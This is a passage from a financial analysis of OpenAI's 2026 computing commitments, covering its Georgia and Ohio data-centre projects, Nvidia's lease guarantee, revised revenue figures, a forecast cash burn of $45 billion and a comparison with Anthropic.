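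The reported total also does not show what cancellation rights OpenAI has, and it might include contracts that OpenAI could leave for a small fee. OpenAI might also be able to delay capacity, resell it to other companies or refuse it if a supplier delivers late. The June reports confirmed that OpenAI's balance sheet was light, but they did not show whether its contracts were flexible in these ways.

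### What a share filing would add

On 8 June, OpenAI had taken a first step towards publishing this information by confidentially submitting a draft S-1, the document a company must file with the SEC before selling shares to the public in the United States. Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* that OpenAI wrote that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" but that filing gave it the option to list sooner. ChainCatcher reported that the March figures came from this draft, while The Next Web attributed them only to financial statements.

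A confidential filing lets the SEC review the document and request changes before investors see it (Fortune, 2026). The company must publish the document at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares.

A public S-1 would include three years of audited results, with notes on leases and purchase commitments. OpenAI would have to describe its major cash needs under existing contracts, separating those due within a year from later ones. It would also have to disclose significant dealings with large shareholders such as Microsoft and explain the main risks to the business.

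Rolfes expected OpenAI to list its big cloud commitments but not to publish a single total without double-counting. If The Information's account is right, OpenAI's statements already contain something close to that total. Rolfes also thought OpenAI would leave out its post-2030 terms with Microsoft, which the companies may not have agreed on yet.

Exit terms would probably remain the hardest part for investors to see. Companies generally have to attach their most important contracts to an S-1, but they can redact terms that are not material to investors and that they treat as confidential, as CoreWeave did with its OpenAI agreement. Investors would also have to wait for these redacted contracts. Altman told Fortune in September that OpenAI would not rush to list, according to Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*. By 1 December the company had moved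 the listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

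## July to September 2026: OpenAI's own site and a higher spending forecast

In March 2026 OpenAI gave up its plans to own data centres, and at the end of that month it had no debt and very small lease liabilities. Over the summer it announced a campus in Georgia that it would develop itself, leased a much larger one in Ohio, and forecast $856 billion of spending on computing and infrastructure by the end of 2030. Each plan does not fit easily with the approach Friar described in January, which was to partner instead of own, keep contracts flexible and make commitments in stages.

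### Project Camellia

On 22 July, OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) introduced Project Camellia, a data center campus near Savannah, Georgia. OpenAI had already supplied the design for SB Energy's site in Milam County, but this was the first campus where it led both design and development. It was contracting with Georgia Power, the local utility, for 3.2 GW of electricity, to be delivered in phases between 2028 and 2032. The agreement runs for 25 years, according to w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026).

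County leaders valued the project at $20 billion, while Katti, OpenAI's infrastructure chief, put it at more than $30 billion. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI plans a $30bn Georgia data centre, and a charm offensive*, $20 billion is what OpenAI pledged to spend in the county to qualify for local incentives, and $30 billion is the cost of the full campus.

Neither figure includes the chips, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In Ohio, Nvidia (2026) expects 10 GW of generation to support 8 GW of computing equipment. At that ratio, the Georgia site could support about 2.6 GW of equipment. Filling the site with chips would cost roughly $90–120 billion at the prices Nvidia gave for Ohio, or three to four times as much as the campus.

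OpenAI has taken on risks in Georgia that SB Energy bears in Texas. It has to obtain permits while opposition to data centres is growing, and it bears the risk of delays and cost overruns unless a partner agrees to share it. It has also promised to pay for all the electrical infrastructure the site needs. At Epoch AI's power price, 3.2 GW would cost about $1.9 billion a year, or $48 billion over 25 years. The companies have not published how much of that OpenAI would owe if it used less power. Georgia Power can also cut deliveries by up to 1 GW when demand is high, which would leave almost a third of the site idle.

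It is still unclear who will own the campus. In July, OpenAI listed financing and the "operating model" among the matters it had not settled, and it was looking for partners to help fund and build the site. If it found none and paid the $30 billion itself, it would spend about 40% of the cash and securities it held in March. If a partner bought the campus and leased it back, the site would still appear on OpenAI's balance sheet.

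Katti said that OpenAI had learned how to design data centres more cheaply and build them faster, which is a good reason for it to lead the work. But only months earlier, lenders had been unwilling to finance OpenAI's own sites on good terms, and its search for partners suggests that it still needed one that could borrow on better terms. OpenAI was also choosing its projects more carefully, and The Next Web reported that it had paused others in the UK and Norway.

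### The Ohio leases

On 9 June, The Information reported that OpenAI was negotiating a 20-year lease on a proposed 10 GW campus in Ohio, according to The News International's *OpenAI eyes major Ohio data center deal with Nvidia support* (2026). OpenAI would control the equipment there, and the whole project could cost at least $500 billion.

OpenAI (2026) announced the agreement on 17 August. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centre, called PORTS-Pike, on and around a former uranium-enrichment plant. OpenAI will lease about 8 GW of computing capacity for 20 years, twice the term that Axios had reported. It signed 17 leases, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*. The first 800 MW should open in 2028 and the rest by 2032. OpenAI pays rent only on completed capacity.

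SB Energy has not published the rent, but its backlog allows a rough estimate. The company reported a data-centre backlog of $430 billion on contracts for nearly 9 GW, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026). If every gigawatt brings in the same amount, Ohio accounts for about $380 billion, or $19 billion a year once all the buildings are open. SB Energy called its backlog a hypothetical estimate, so the real rent could be quite different.

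That is about $2.4 billion per gigawatt a year, far below the $13 billion that Oracle seems to charge. The price is lower mainly because SB Energy's customers supply their own servers and chips, according to Quartr's *SB Energy Registration filing summary* (2026). The next table adds those costs, using Nvidia's estimate of $150–200 billion for the first 4.25 GW of its equipment.

| Yearly cost of one gigawatt | Ohio lease | Oracle contract |
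|---|---|---|
| Rent or service fee | $2.4bn | $13bn |
| Chips, spread over five years | $7.1bn–$9.4bn | Included |
| Electricity | $0.6bn | Included |
| Total before interest and staff | $10.1bn–$12.4bn | $13bn |

OpenAI could therefore save some money by leasing a building directly. But if it borrowed to buy the chips at 8%, interest would add about $2 billion a year, which could use up the whole saving. It would also have to raise a huge sum upfront. OpenAI and Nvidia have discussed financing for up to $350 billion of chips at the site, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*. That is about what chips for all 8 GW would cost.

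OpenAI can terminate the leases or claim other remedies if SB Energy misses certain milestones, according to *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). This protects OpenAI if a building is late, but there is no public sign that it could leave because it had too few customers. The campus must use Nvidia's equipment exclusively, with limited exceptions. If AMD's chips or the ones OpenAI is designing with Broadcom become cheaper, OpenAI will have to install most of them elsewhere. The Nvidia requirement clearly departs from Friar's description of contracts that are flexible across hardware.

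OpenAI also has a financial interest in its landlord, SB Energy, which gave it warrants for leasing the Milam County site. The warrants were worth $5.5 billion at the end of June. SB Energy will account for them as a discount on OpenAI's rent, according to w.media's *SoftBank's AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*. TechRepublic reported that SB Energy had committed to spend only $50 million on OpenAI's products through 2028.

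### How Nvidia's guarantee works

SB Energy has to borrow most of the construction cost, and its lenders depend on 20 years of rent from OpenAI, which loses money and has no investment-grade credit rating. Nvidia's guarantee should let SB Energy borrow more, or at a lower rate. The government "backstop" that Friar described in November 2025 would have had the same effect.

Lilly (2026) reported in *OpenAI Seeks $250 Billion NVIDIA Guarantee For Ohio Data Center* that the companies were discussing a $250 billion guarantee in late July. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day on the news. Hong (2026) reported in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* that the figure was below $120 billion by 14 August and that the companies signed at $105 billion three days later.

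Most of the reduction came from covering less of the site. If the $250 billion was for all 8 GW, it came to about $31 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $25 billion for each of the 4.25 GW in the final guarantee. Nvidia has an option to support the rest. If it declines, OpenAI must find another guarantor, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank's SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026). SB Energy can terminate leases if the required support does not arrive in time, so nearly half of the campus still depends on securing another guarantee.

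Nvidia (2026) described the terms in its report for the quarter to 26 July. The guarantee takes effect in nine phases, as each part of the site opens and its lease begins. It covers defined portions of the rent and power payments, and the amount falls over each 20-year lease. It ends early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating, so State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) called the guarantee a substitute credit rating.

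If OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults, or fails to pay its rent, Nvidia owes the difference between a guaranteed minimum value for the lease and whatever a new tenant or buyer pays. Suppose the minimum for one phase is $10 billion. If a new lease is worth $9 billion, Nvidia pays $1 billion. If demand has collapsed and the new lease is worth only $3 billion, Nvidia pays $7 billion. The lenders are equally protected in both cases, provided Nvidia can pay.

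Nvidia has not published the minimum values. The rent estimate above implies that 20 years of payments for 4.25 GW have a present value of about $100 billion at an 8% discount rate, close to the $105 billion cap. If that estimate is right, Nvidia has covered nearly all the value of the rent in the worst case. The guarantee does not cover the construction period, so lenders still need protection from SB Energy or SoftBank if the buildings are late or unfinished.

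### What Nvidia gains and risks

Nvidia estimated in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that each generation of its equipment installed in the first 4.25 GW would bring in $150–200 billion of revenue. At the gross margin it reported in late 2025, the lower figure would leave about $110 billion after direct costs. One generation could therefore earn Nvidia slightly more than the guarantee's maximum cost, and the site should last through several generations. Nvidia also invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

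It could also afford a large loss. Its tax charge implies a pre-tax profit of roughly $70 billion in the quarter to July, and at that rate it would earn $105 billion before tax in less than five months.

The guarantee is risky because Nvidia would probably have to pay when its own business was weak. Nvidia argued that other customers could take over the site, because so many developers already use its chips and software. State of AI considered this plausible in normal times but pointed out that nobody has ever had to find a new tenant for an AI campus of several gigawatts, and that OpenAI's insolvency would be a bad time to look for one. As with Oracle's data centres, much would depend on why OpenAI failed, since a general slump would also reduce Nvidia's chip sales.

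OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for anything Nvidia pays. State of AI noted that this promise would come due only after OpenAI had failed to pay its rent. The promise could still help Nvidia if OpenAI were temporarily short of cash, but in a bankruptcy Nvidia would probably recover only part of its money.

Nvidia denied that the arrangement was circular financing, saying "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." This is true as long as OpenAI pays, because Nvidia pays nothing under the guarantee unless OpenAI defaults. But OpenAI said it would fund the rent partly with capital from investors, and Nvidia had agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI that spring. The financing of the chips matters more, because if Nvidia also lends OpenAI the money for them, or guarantees those loans, its profit on the chips will depend on the same customer as the guarantee. In August, Nvidia signed preliminary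 agreements with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure from other investors, which could move some of that risk to those investors.

### Why the leases would reach OpenAI's balance sheet

The Ohio contracts seem to meet the test for a lease easily. They cover particular buildings, and OpenAI will use all the capacity and decide what its equipment there does. So OpenAI will probably have to record each lease when SB Energy hands over that part of the site. Nvidia's guarantee does not change this, because OpenAI still owes the rent.

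At the estimated rent and a discount rate of 8%, the first 800 MW would create a lease liability of about $19 billion in 2028, roughly 25 times what OpenAI reportedly had in March 2026. All 8 GW would bring the total close to $190 billion by 2032. The liability would be smaller if part of SB Energy's backlog is for electricity or services, which companies can account for separately from rent. Any loans OpenAI takes out to buy chips would be additional debt.

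OpenAI was still partnering in Ohio, but its balance sheet will stay light only until the buildings open.

### The Ohio site in December 2026

SB Energy had barely started construction by December. Satellite images from late October and early November showed cleared land near the first two building sites but no foundations, according to Cape Fear Advisors. SB Energy had no data centre in operation anywhere.

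Electricity is the larger problem. The first 800 MW can mostly use existing power lines, but the rest depends on about 9.2 GW of new gas plants that SB Energy does not expect to own. In *FAST-41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center*, a notice to federal permitting officials, SB Energy wrote that the US Commerce Department had awarded funding for the plants under a trade agreement with Japan. But in its share filing, it wrote that it had no agreement with any government body on their funding or construction, and in November it still described them as "not yet financed or constructed". State officials had scheduled hearings on the first plant, of 1.77 GW, for December and January. A 5 GW plant had not reached the application stage by mid-November.

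Pike County approved a non-binding term sheet for the campus on 18 November (Salley, 2026). The proposed terms would exempt each building from property tax for 15 years in return for fixed payments (Pike County, 2026). SB Energy was considering whether to delay its share listing into 2027, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*.

Nvidia had made no payments under any of its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). This is weak evidence about OpenAI's credit, because none of the Ohio guarantees had taken effect. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) noted that Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive by mid-November, so his successor will probably decide whether to guarantee the rest of the site.

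### The July presentation

On 18 September, the Financial Times described a presentation that OpenAI had prepared in July for a computing deal. OpenAI expected to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, and expected revenue to rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. It expected to burn $278 billion of cash over the same years, down from about $305 billion in its May forecast.

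Stan explained that spending could rise while cash burn fell because partners were financing much of the construction. For example, suppose OpenAI needs $35 billion of chips at the start of 2029. If it buys them, it spends $35 billion before the end of 2030. If a partner buys them and charges OpenAI $8.5 billion a year for five years, OpenAI pays $17 billion by the end of 2030 and $25.5 billion later. It pays more in total, but its cash burn through 2030 is $18 billion lower.

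Higher revenue has the same effect, and it could explain the forecast without help from partners. If revenue grows by the same percentage every year, the published figures fit together as follows.

| 2026–2030 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | About $760bn |
| Cash burn | $278bn |
| Total cash spending implied | About $1,040bn |
| Computing and infrastructure | $856bn |
| Left for all other costs | About $180bn |

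The last row averages $36 billion a year for staff, marketing and everything else, about twice what OpenAI spent in 2025 excluding what it owed Microsoft. That seems plausible for a company growing this fast, so OpenAI could be planning to pay the whole $856 billion from its own cash.

The comparison is also less surprising because the drop in cash burn is measured against a forecast made in May, while the rise in spending is measured against a target given in February. OpenAI may already have raised its spending plans by May.

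The forecast depends on revenue growing nearly tenfold in four years. If revenue reached $280 billion in 2030, about what OpenAI had forecast in February, the five-year total would be roughly $115 billion lower, and with the same spending OpenAI would burn about $395 billion. OpenAI also had a reason to be optimistic, since the presentation was meant to persuade a partner that it could pay. By December it was forecasting a larger burn again.

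### Comparing the totals

OpenAI's totals cover different periods and count different things, though reporters often treated them as successive versions of one number. $665 billion appears twice because reporters used it for both a forecast and a total of signed commitments.

| Total | Date | Period | What it counts | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4tn | October–November 2025 | Eight years, to 2033 | Announced capacity, probably including running costs and much that was not binding | $175bn |
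| About $600bn | February 2026 | To 2030 | Computing target given to investors | $120bn |
| $665bn | February 2026 | To 2030 | Internal forecast of the cost of training and running models | $133bn |
| About $665bn | 31 March 2026 | Not published | Signed purchase commitments | Unknown |
| $856bn | July 2026 | 2026–2030 | Computing and infrastructure | $171bn |

By July, little remained of February's cut, and OpenAI was planning to spend almost as much per year, on average, as Altman's $1.4 trillion implied. The July plan may even be higher for the years to 2030, since much of his total was probably planned for after that. Some of the increase since February could come from a broader definition, because the July figure includes infrastructure and the February target covered only computing.

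Totals that stop in 2030 also leave out most of the rent on the Ohio leases. Nvidia expects the first 4.25 GW to open between 2028 and 2030. Even if all of it opened at the start of 2028, OpenAI would pay about $30 billion of the estimated $380 billion by the end of 2030.

OpenAI signed those leases after the March accounts. Their estimated rent and the reported $665 billion of purchase commitments add up to more than $1 trillion, excluding the cost of any chips for Ohio. The rent is less certain than the other commitments because OpenAI owes it only if SB Energy finishes the buildings and finds the power to run them.

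## October to December 2026: weaker revenue and a larger cash burn

OpenAI's summer plans depended on revenue growing nearly tenfold in four years. In October, investors learned that the company's revenue was lower than they had thought, and revenue then stayed flat for at least two months. By December, OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, far more than it had planned.

### $50 billion or $70 billion?

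In September, several news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $70 billion, a figure the company had given at an investor event. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualized revenue for September was almost $50 billion. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the gap came mainly from an attempt to match how Anthropic counts its sales, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*.

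Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gave the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both companies comply with US accounting rules, because the right method depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

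Ordinary commissions can't explain a $20 billion gap. Cloud companies keep about 16% of what Anthropic earns through them, according to the Reuters analysis. At that rate, OpenAI's partners would have to sell $125 billion of its products a year to keep $20 billion, far more than the whole $70 billion. Either the partners keep much more of some sales, or the higher figure included sales that earn OpenAI little or nothing. Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's technology may be an example, since Microsoft stopped sharing that revenue with OpenAI in April.

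Anthropic's revenue would change much less under OpenAI's method. About half of its 2025 revenue came through cloud partners, so leaving out their 16% share of those sales would lower the total by about 8%. The $65 billion of annualized revenue it reached in July would become about $60 billion.

The lower figure for OpenAI fits its quarterly revenue. Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙) of Wallstreetcn reported that annualized revenue was about $30 billion at the end of July, or $2.5 billion a month. If monthly revenue then rose steadily to about $4.2 billion in September, the quarter would total about $10 billion, the figure OpenAI reported.

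Shares in OpenAI's suppliers fell on the day of the correction, although it did not change how much cash OpenAI had. Oracle lost more than 5.5%, CoreWeave more than 7% and Nvidia about 3%, according to Bao. Investors had some reason to react, because OpenAI cannot pay for computing with money that its partners keep. At the Oracle contract's price, $20 billion a year would rent about 1.5 GW of computing capacity.

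### Third-quarter results

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the three months to September was $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the loss was about $13.5 billion including share-based pay. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, compared this with Anthropic's loss of $567 million. Anthropic's revenue and cash flow in the table come from Yang Liang (杨亮) of the Chinese technology site DoNews.

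| | OpenAI, first quarter | OpenAI, third quarter | Anthropic, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.7bn | About $10bn | Nearly $17bn |
| Operating loss, including pay in shares | $9.3bn | About $13.5bn | $0.6bn |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | $1.63 | $1.35 | $0.03 |
| Operating loss without pay in shares | $7bn | $10.9bn | Not published |
| Cash flow | –$3.7bn | Not published | +$2.6bn |

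OpenAI's loss grew by 45% between the two quarters while its revenue grew by 75%, so its loss fell as a share of revenue. Anthropic was already close to breaking even on much higher revenue.

Anthropic's results may look worse in later years. Mills pointed out that its good second-quarter results largely came before computing deals that will cost it hundreds of billions of dollars. Like OpenAI, it will have to pay for that capacity even if its growth slows.

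Bao also cited Anthropic's prospectus, which gives a net loss of $42 billion for 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion. Most of that loss cannot have come from running the business, because the Financial Times found that Anthropic's total operating losses since its founding were smaller than OpenAI's $13.5 billion operating loss in one quarter. The rest was probably a revaluation of investors' rights, like the one that tripled OpenAI's net loss in the same year.

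### The $45 billion forecast

On 1 December, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that OpenAI's spending had accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. The $45 billion forecast was about 80% higher than the earlier one, which implies an earlier forecast of about $25 billion. That matches the forecast OpenAI made in February.

OpenAI now expected revenue of $35 billion for 2026, about 16% more than its earlier forecast of roughly $30 billion, so disappointing sales did not cause its overspending.

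| 2026 | February forecast | December forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $30bn | $35bn |
| Cash burn | $25bn | $45bn |
| Total cash spending implied | About $55bn | $80bn |

OpenAI therefore expected to spend about $25 billion more than it had planned ten months earlier. Yang named large computing contracts and hardware development as the main causes. The hardware includes a custom AI chip code-named Jalapeño and a consumer device. OpenAI also has to run ChatGPT for hundreds of millions of free users. Nobody has published how much each item contributed, so it is unclear how much of the overrun OpenAI chose and how much it owed under existing contracts.

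In 2025 OpenAI's cash burn was less than half of its operating loss. If its losses in the second and fourth quarters of 2026 match the average of the first and third, its operating loss for the year will be about $46 billion, almost the same as its cash burn. Several billion dollars of that loss is employee pay in shares, which uses no cash, so OpenAI must be spending cash on things it has not yet recorded as costs, such as equipment and deposits, or paying bills left over from 2025.

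The second explanation would support IFR's report in January that postponed bills were coming due. The bankers' projections in that report implied a cash burn of $37.5 billion, which was much more accurate than OpenAI's own forecast at the time. OpenAI avoided the cash shortage the bankers expected because it raised so much money in the spring.

### Tripling revenue in 2027

OpenAI told investors that its revenue would triple to about $105 billion in 2027 and that it would burn another $40 billion. These figures imply total cash spending of $145 billion, 81% more than in 2026.

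OpenAI's revenue growth had stopped by the time the forecast became public. Its annualized revenue was still $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026). The company had expected nearly 20% more. The Journal blamed slowing demand from businesses and consumers.

OpenAI can still reach its 2026 revenue forecast if its monthly revenue stays at September's level of $4.2 billion. It took in about $22.4 billion in the first three quarters, so it needs another $12.6 billion in the fourth, or $4.2 billion a month.

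The 2027 forecast of $105 billion is much more demanding. If OpenAI starts the year at $4.2 billion a month, its revenue has to grow by about 11% every month to meet the forecast. Annualized revenue would reach about $175 billion by December 2027. Revenue grew at about that average rate from the end of 2025 to September 2026, but much of the increase came in August and September.

OpenAI said it was "rapidly growing", according to Fortune (2026). The Chinese finance site JRJ reported that OpenAI had told the Financial Times that its annualized revenue rose by more than 70% in the third quarter and that its enterprise business doubled. Those figures don't contradict the Journal's report, because the third quarter ended just before the growth stopped. A source told CNBC that OpenAI "believes broader trend lines remain strong". Two flat months are too few to rule that out, especially because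 OpenAI's revenue had just risen by two-thirds in two months.

OpenAI also reported 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom almost 100 million, or about 8%, pay. That share was roughly 5% a year earlier, and HSBC had assumed in its model that it would reach 10% only by 2030. More than half of that increase came within a year, although many of the new customers may be on cheaper plans.

The next table shows how long OpenAI's money might last. Yang reported that the company had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September. It would have about $85 billion at the end of the year if it burned $15 billion in the fourth quarter. The estimate assumes spending of $145 billion in 2027 and leaves out any instalments still due from the spring funding round.

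| Revenue in 2027 | Cash burn | Cash left at the end of 2027 | With another $20bn from investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $105bn, as forecast | $40bn | $45bn | $65bn |
| $70bn, double the 2026 figure | $75bn | $10bn | $30bn |
| $50bn, no growth from November | $95bn | –$10bn | $10bn |

OpenAI would probably get through 2027 even if its revenue only doubled, and it could cut research, marketing and some of its computing if sales were weak. But after a year like the one in the second row, it would enter 2028 with little cash and larger computing bills. It would then need to raise a lot of money from investors who had just seen it miss its forecast by a third.

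### A smaller funding round

Investors were already harder to convince. In September, OpenAI had planned to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it was seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had given investors more time to decide, the Financial Times reported. Around the start of October, Friar had said the company was well capitalised, according to Bao.

The lower valuation is still 47% above March's $852 billion, and raising $20 billion would dilute OpenAI's existing owners by only about 1.6%. But the money would cover only about six months of the cash burn forecast for 2027.

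Investors could also choose Anthropic, which raised more than $100 billion in November in the largest share listing on record, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The Financial Times put its value at about $1.4 trillion at the start of December. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the newspaper, "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another."

The third-quarter results support that investor's view. At that quarter's rate, OpenAI's annual revenue would be about $40 billion and Anthropic's about $68 billion. Investors in OpenAI's new round would be paying 31 times that revenue, compared with about 21 times for Anthropic, which loses far less money. They would need to believe that OpenAI will grow much faster than Anthropic, but both companies' revenue grew by about 50% in the third quarter.

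Anthropic may be overpriced too. The research firm New Constructs valued the company at only about $150 billion before its listing. According to Bao, the firm called the listing the most ridiculous of 2026.

Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI's listing, now planned for the first half of 2027, might have to value the company below $1.25 trillion unless the mood about AI improves quickly. That makes the current funding round harder to sell, since anyone who buys in could soon hold shares worth less than they paid.

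OpenAI also plans to borrow, as Anthropic does. Its balance sheet would then no longer be free of debt, the part of Friar's "light balance sheet" claim that is easiest to check. Borrowing would be expensive because OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies. Having no debt helps a borrower, but lenders care mainly about how it will pay the interest, and OpenAI would pay it with money raised from investors.

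### Unsold servers and falling rents

In autumn 2025, the best argument against the claim that companies were building too much was that computing power was scarce. It became even scarcer in early 2026, when finding chips to rent was like booking "the last flight out", according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. (A GPU is the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.)

By late November the market had begun to change. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". In the publication's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers said some AI start-ups seemed to have rented more servers than they needed.

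The price data are mixed. Most of the figures below come from the Chinese news agency Cailian Press (财联社, 2026), and the first comes from the Chinese finance site CFi (中财网, 2026). The B200 and B300 are chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

| Rental | Change in price | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| B200 by the hour, over about three months to early December | +40%, from $6.38 to $8.92 | Ornn, a chip-rental platform |
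| B200 by the hour, 8–24 November | –8.8% | Ornn |
| B200 and B300 for three to five years, compared with October | –20% | Head of the start-up Featherless AI |
| Some advanced Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, over a few weeks | –30% to –40% | The Information |
| Small groups of Blackwell chips from SpaceX | –20% to –33%, from about $15 an hour to $10–12 | SemiAnalysis |

Hourly rents depend on how many chips are available now, while multi-year rents also depend on how many will be available in 2028. The combination of high hourly rents and falling long-term rents suggests that chips were still scarce but that renters and suppliers expected the shortage to ease. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, wrote that the fall had only just begun. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, confirmed the company's price cut but said rents for the large groups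 of chips used in training were still rising.

Part of the fall had little to do with demand. A new US export rule left more chips for sale in the American market, at least for a while. Higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres also reduced orders. If servers are unsold because there are too few buildings with power to house them, finished data centres are still scarce despite the plentiful supply of chips. This would be bad for Nvidia but might help Oracle, which has sites already running.

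Borrowing costs are a more lasting problem because, as the IMF warned in January, the industry will need much more debt. A data centre that is profitable with loans at 6% might not be at 9%, even with the same customers.

Falling rents would also affect OpenAI, because it signed long contracts at fixed prices. Suppose it pays $13 billion per gigawatt a year, has 0.4 GW that it does not need, and its supplier allows it to sublet that capacity. It owes $5.2 billion a year for the 0.4 GW. If rents are 35% below the contract price, it gets back $3.4 billion and loses $1.8 billion.

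So far, OpenAI's prices do not seem unusual. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that recent five-year contracts cost between $9.7 billion and $18.7 billion per gigawatt a year. Reducing the top of that range by 35% gives about $12 billion, only slightly less than the Oracle contract seems to cost.

According to the same research, CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 billion per gigawatt a year, two to four times as much as the five-year ones. OpenAI pays Oracle a fairly typical five-year price, which suggests that it did not buy much freedom to leave early.

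Anthropic seems to have bought more of that freedom. HSBC estimated that SpaceX charges Anthropic and Google between $22 billion and $50 billion per gigawatt a year, under contracts they can leave with 90 days' notice after an initial period. In late November, Parekh (2026) wrote in his technology newsletter that Anthropic was handing back chips as SpaceX cut its rents. Anthropic may have needed less computing power or found cheaper capacity elsewhere. In either case, it could stop paying within months.

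### Nvidia's support for its customers

Concerns about circular financing also became more pressing. According to CFi, Nvidia had promised up to $118 billion in guarantees to support its customers. That figure probably includes the $105 billion for OpenAI's Ohio site. Nvidia had also invested in many of the small cloud companies that buy its chips.

Huang's sudden resignation put this support in doubt. The Information's *Nscale, Firmus Deals Hinge on Nvidia Extending Investment Sprint* reported that deals at two data-centre companies depended on his successor continuing the policy. According to Deutscher, sources told Reuters in November that the SEC was examining possible accounting issues at Nvidia. Nvidia had still not filed its quarterly report by 4 December, more than two weeks after announcing its results.

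None of this shows that Nvidia's sales were artificial. But if demand was as strong as Nvidia said, its customers should be able to find other investors when Nvidia invests less. If many cannot, some of Nvidia's past sales depended on its own money.

### More use, lower prices

AI companies usually charge software developers by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* tracks the average price of a million tokens across many models. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that this price fell steeply in 2026 while the price of renting chips rose. He attributed the fall to cheap open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

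Customers used many more tokens as a result, but their spending growth slowed sharply. If the price of a token halves and customers use 60% more tokens, revenue falls by 20% (0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8). Khosla's count of API calls would not have shown the slowdown in spending.

Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software to businesses, told Phillips that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending fastest. They had found that cheap models were good enough for much of their work. This is worrying for OpenAI, which needs its business customers to spend far more by 2030. Ramp's data cover only its own customers, though, and may miss large companies that buy AI through their cloud contracts.

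Phillips concluded that the AI industry was losing more and more money on its basic service, but prices alone do not show this. If better software lets a chip produce three times as many tokens an hour, a company can halve its price, pay 40% more rent and still earn a larger margin. Anthropic came close to breaking even during the same price war, so at least one company could sustain those prices.

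### OpenAI or the whole industry?

OpenAI's problems would matter much less to the rest of the industry if its customers were just moving to Anthropic. Anthropic first passed OpenAI in quarterly revenue in the second quarter of 2026, with $11.5 billion against $6.7 billion. OpenAI's revenue grew only 18% from the first quarter.

But the market was not collapsing in the third quarter, and OpenAI did not lose any more share to Anthropic. The two companies' combined revenue grew by almost half in three months, from about $18 billion to $27 billion, and Anthropic's share stayed at 63%. These figures count Anthropic's partner sales in full, which slightly overstates its lead.

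The fourth quarter is harder to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose 4% the day after the Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was flat, probably because investors expected Anthropic to benefit. But CoreWeave fell 12%, and its competitors Nebius and Iren each fell 11%. Nebius and Iren do not depend on OpenAI as CoreWeave does, so investors would have had less reason to sell them if they had thought customers were only switching from OpenAI to Anthropic. They may have feared lower rents for all computing providers, although news of Nvidia's late filing came out at the same time and probably explains part of the fall.

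Ramp's figures and the Journal's account of weaker demand also point to a wider slowdown, but sources had told Reuters that Anthropic's annualized revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of the year. If Anthropic reaches that figure while OpenAI stays near $50 billion, OpenAI will have lost a large share of a growing market. If Anthropic stalls too, the whole industry has a problem, because its suppliers are building for much faster growth at both companies.

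Suppliers with contracts tied to OpenAI would still suffer if it lost market share. Anthropic has already signed contracts for a lot of computing power elsewhere, and with rents falling, it could ask Oracle for a lower price than OpenAI agreed to pay. Oracle would keep its data centres busy but might not earn enough to cover its own rent and debt.
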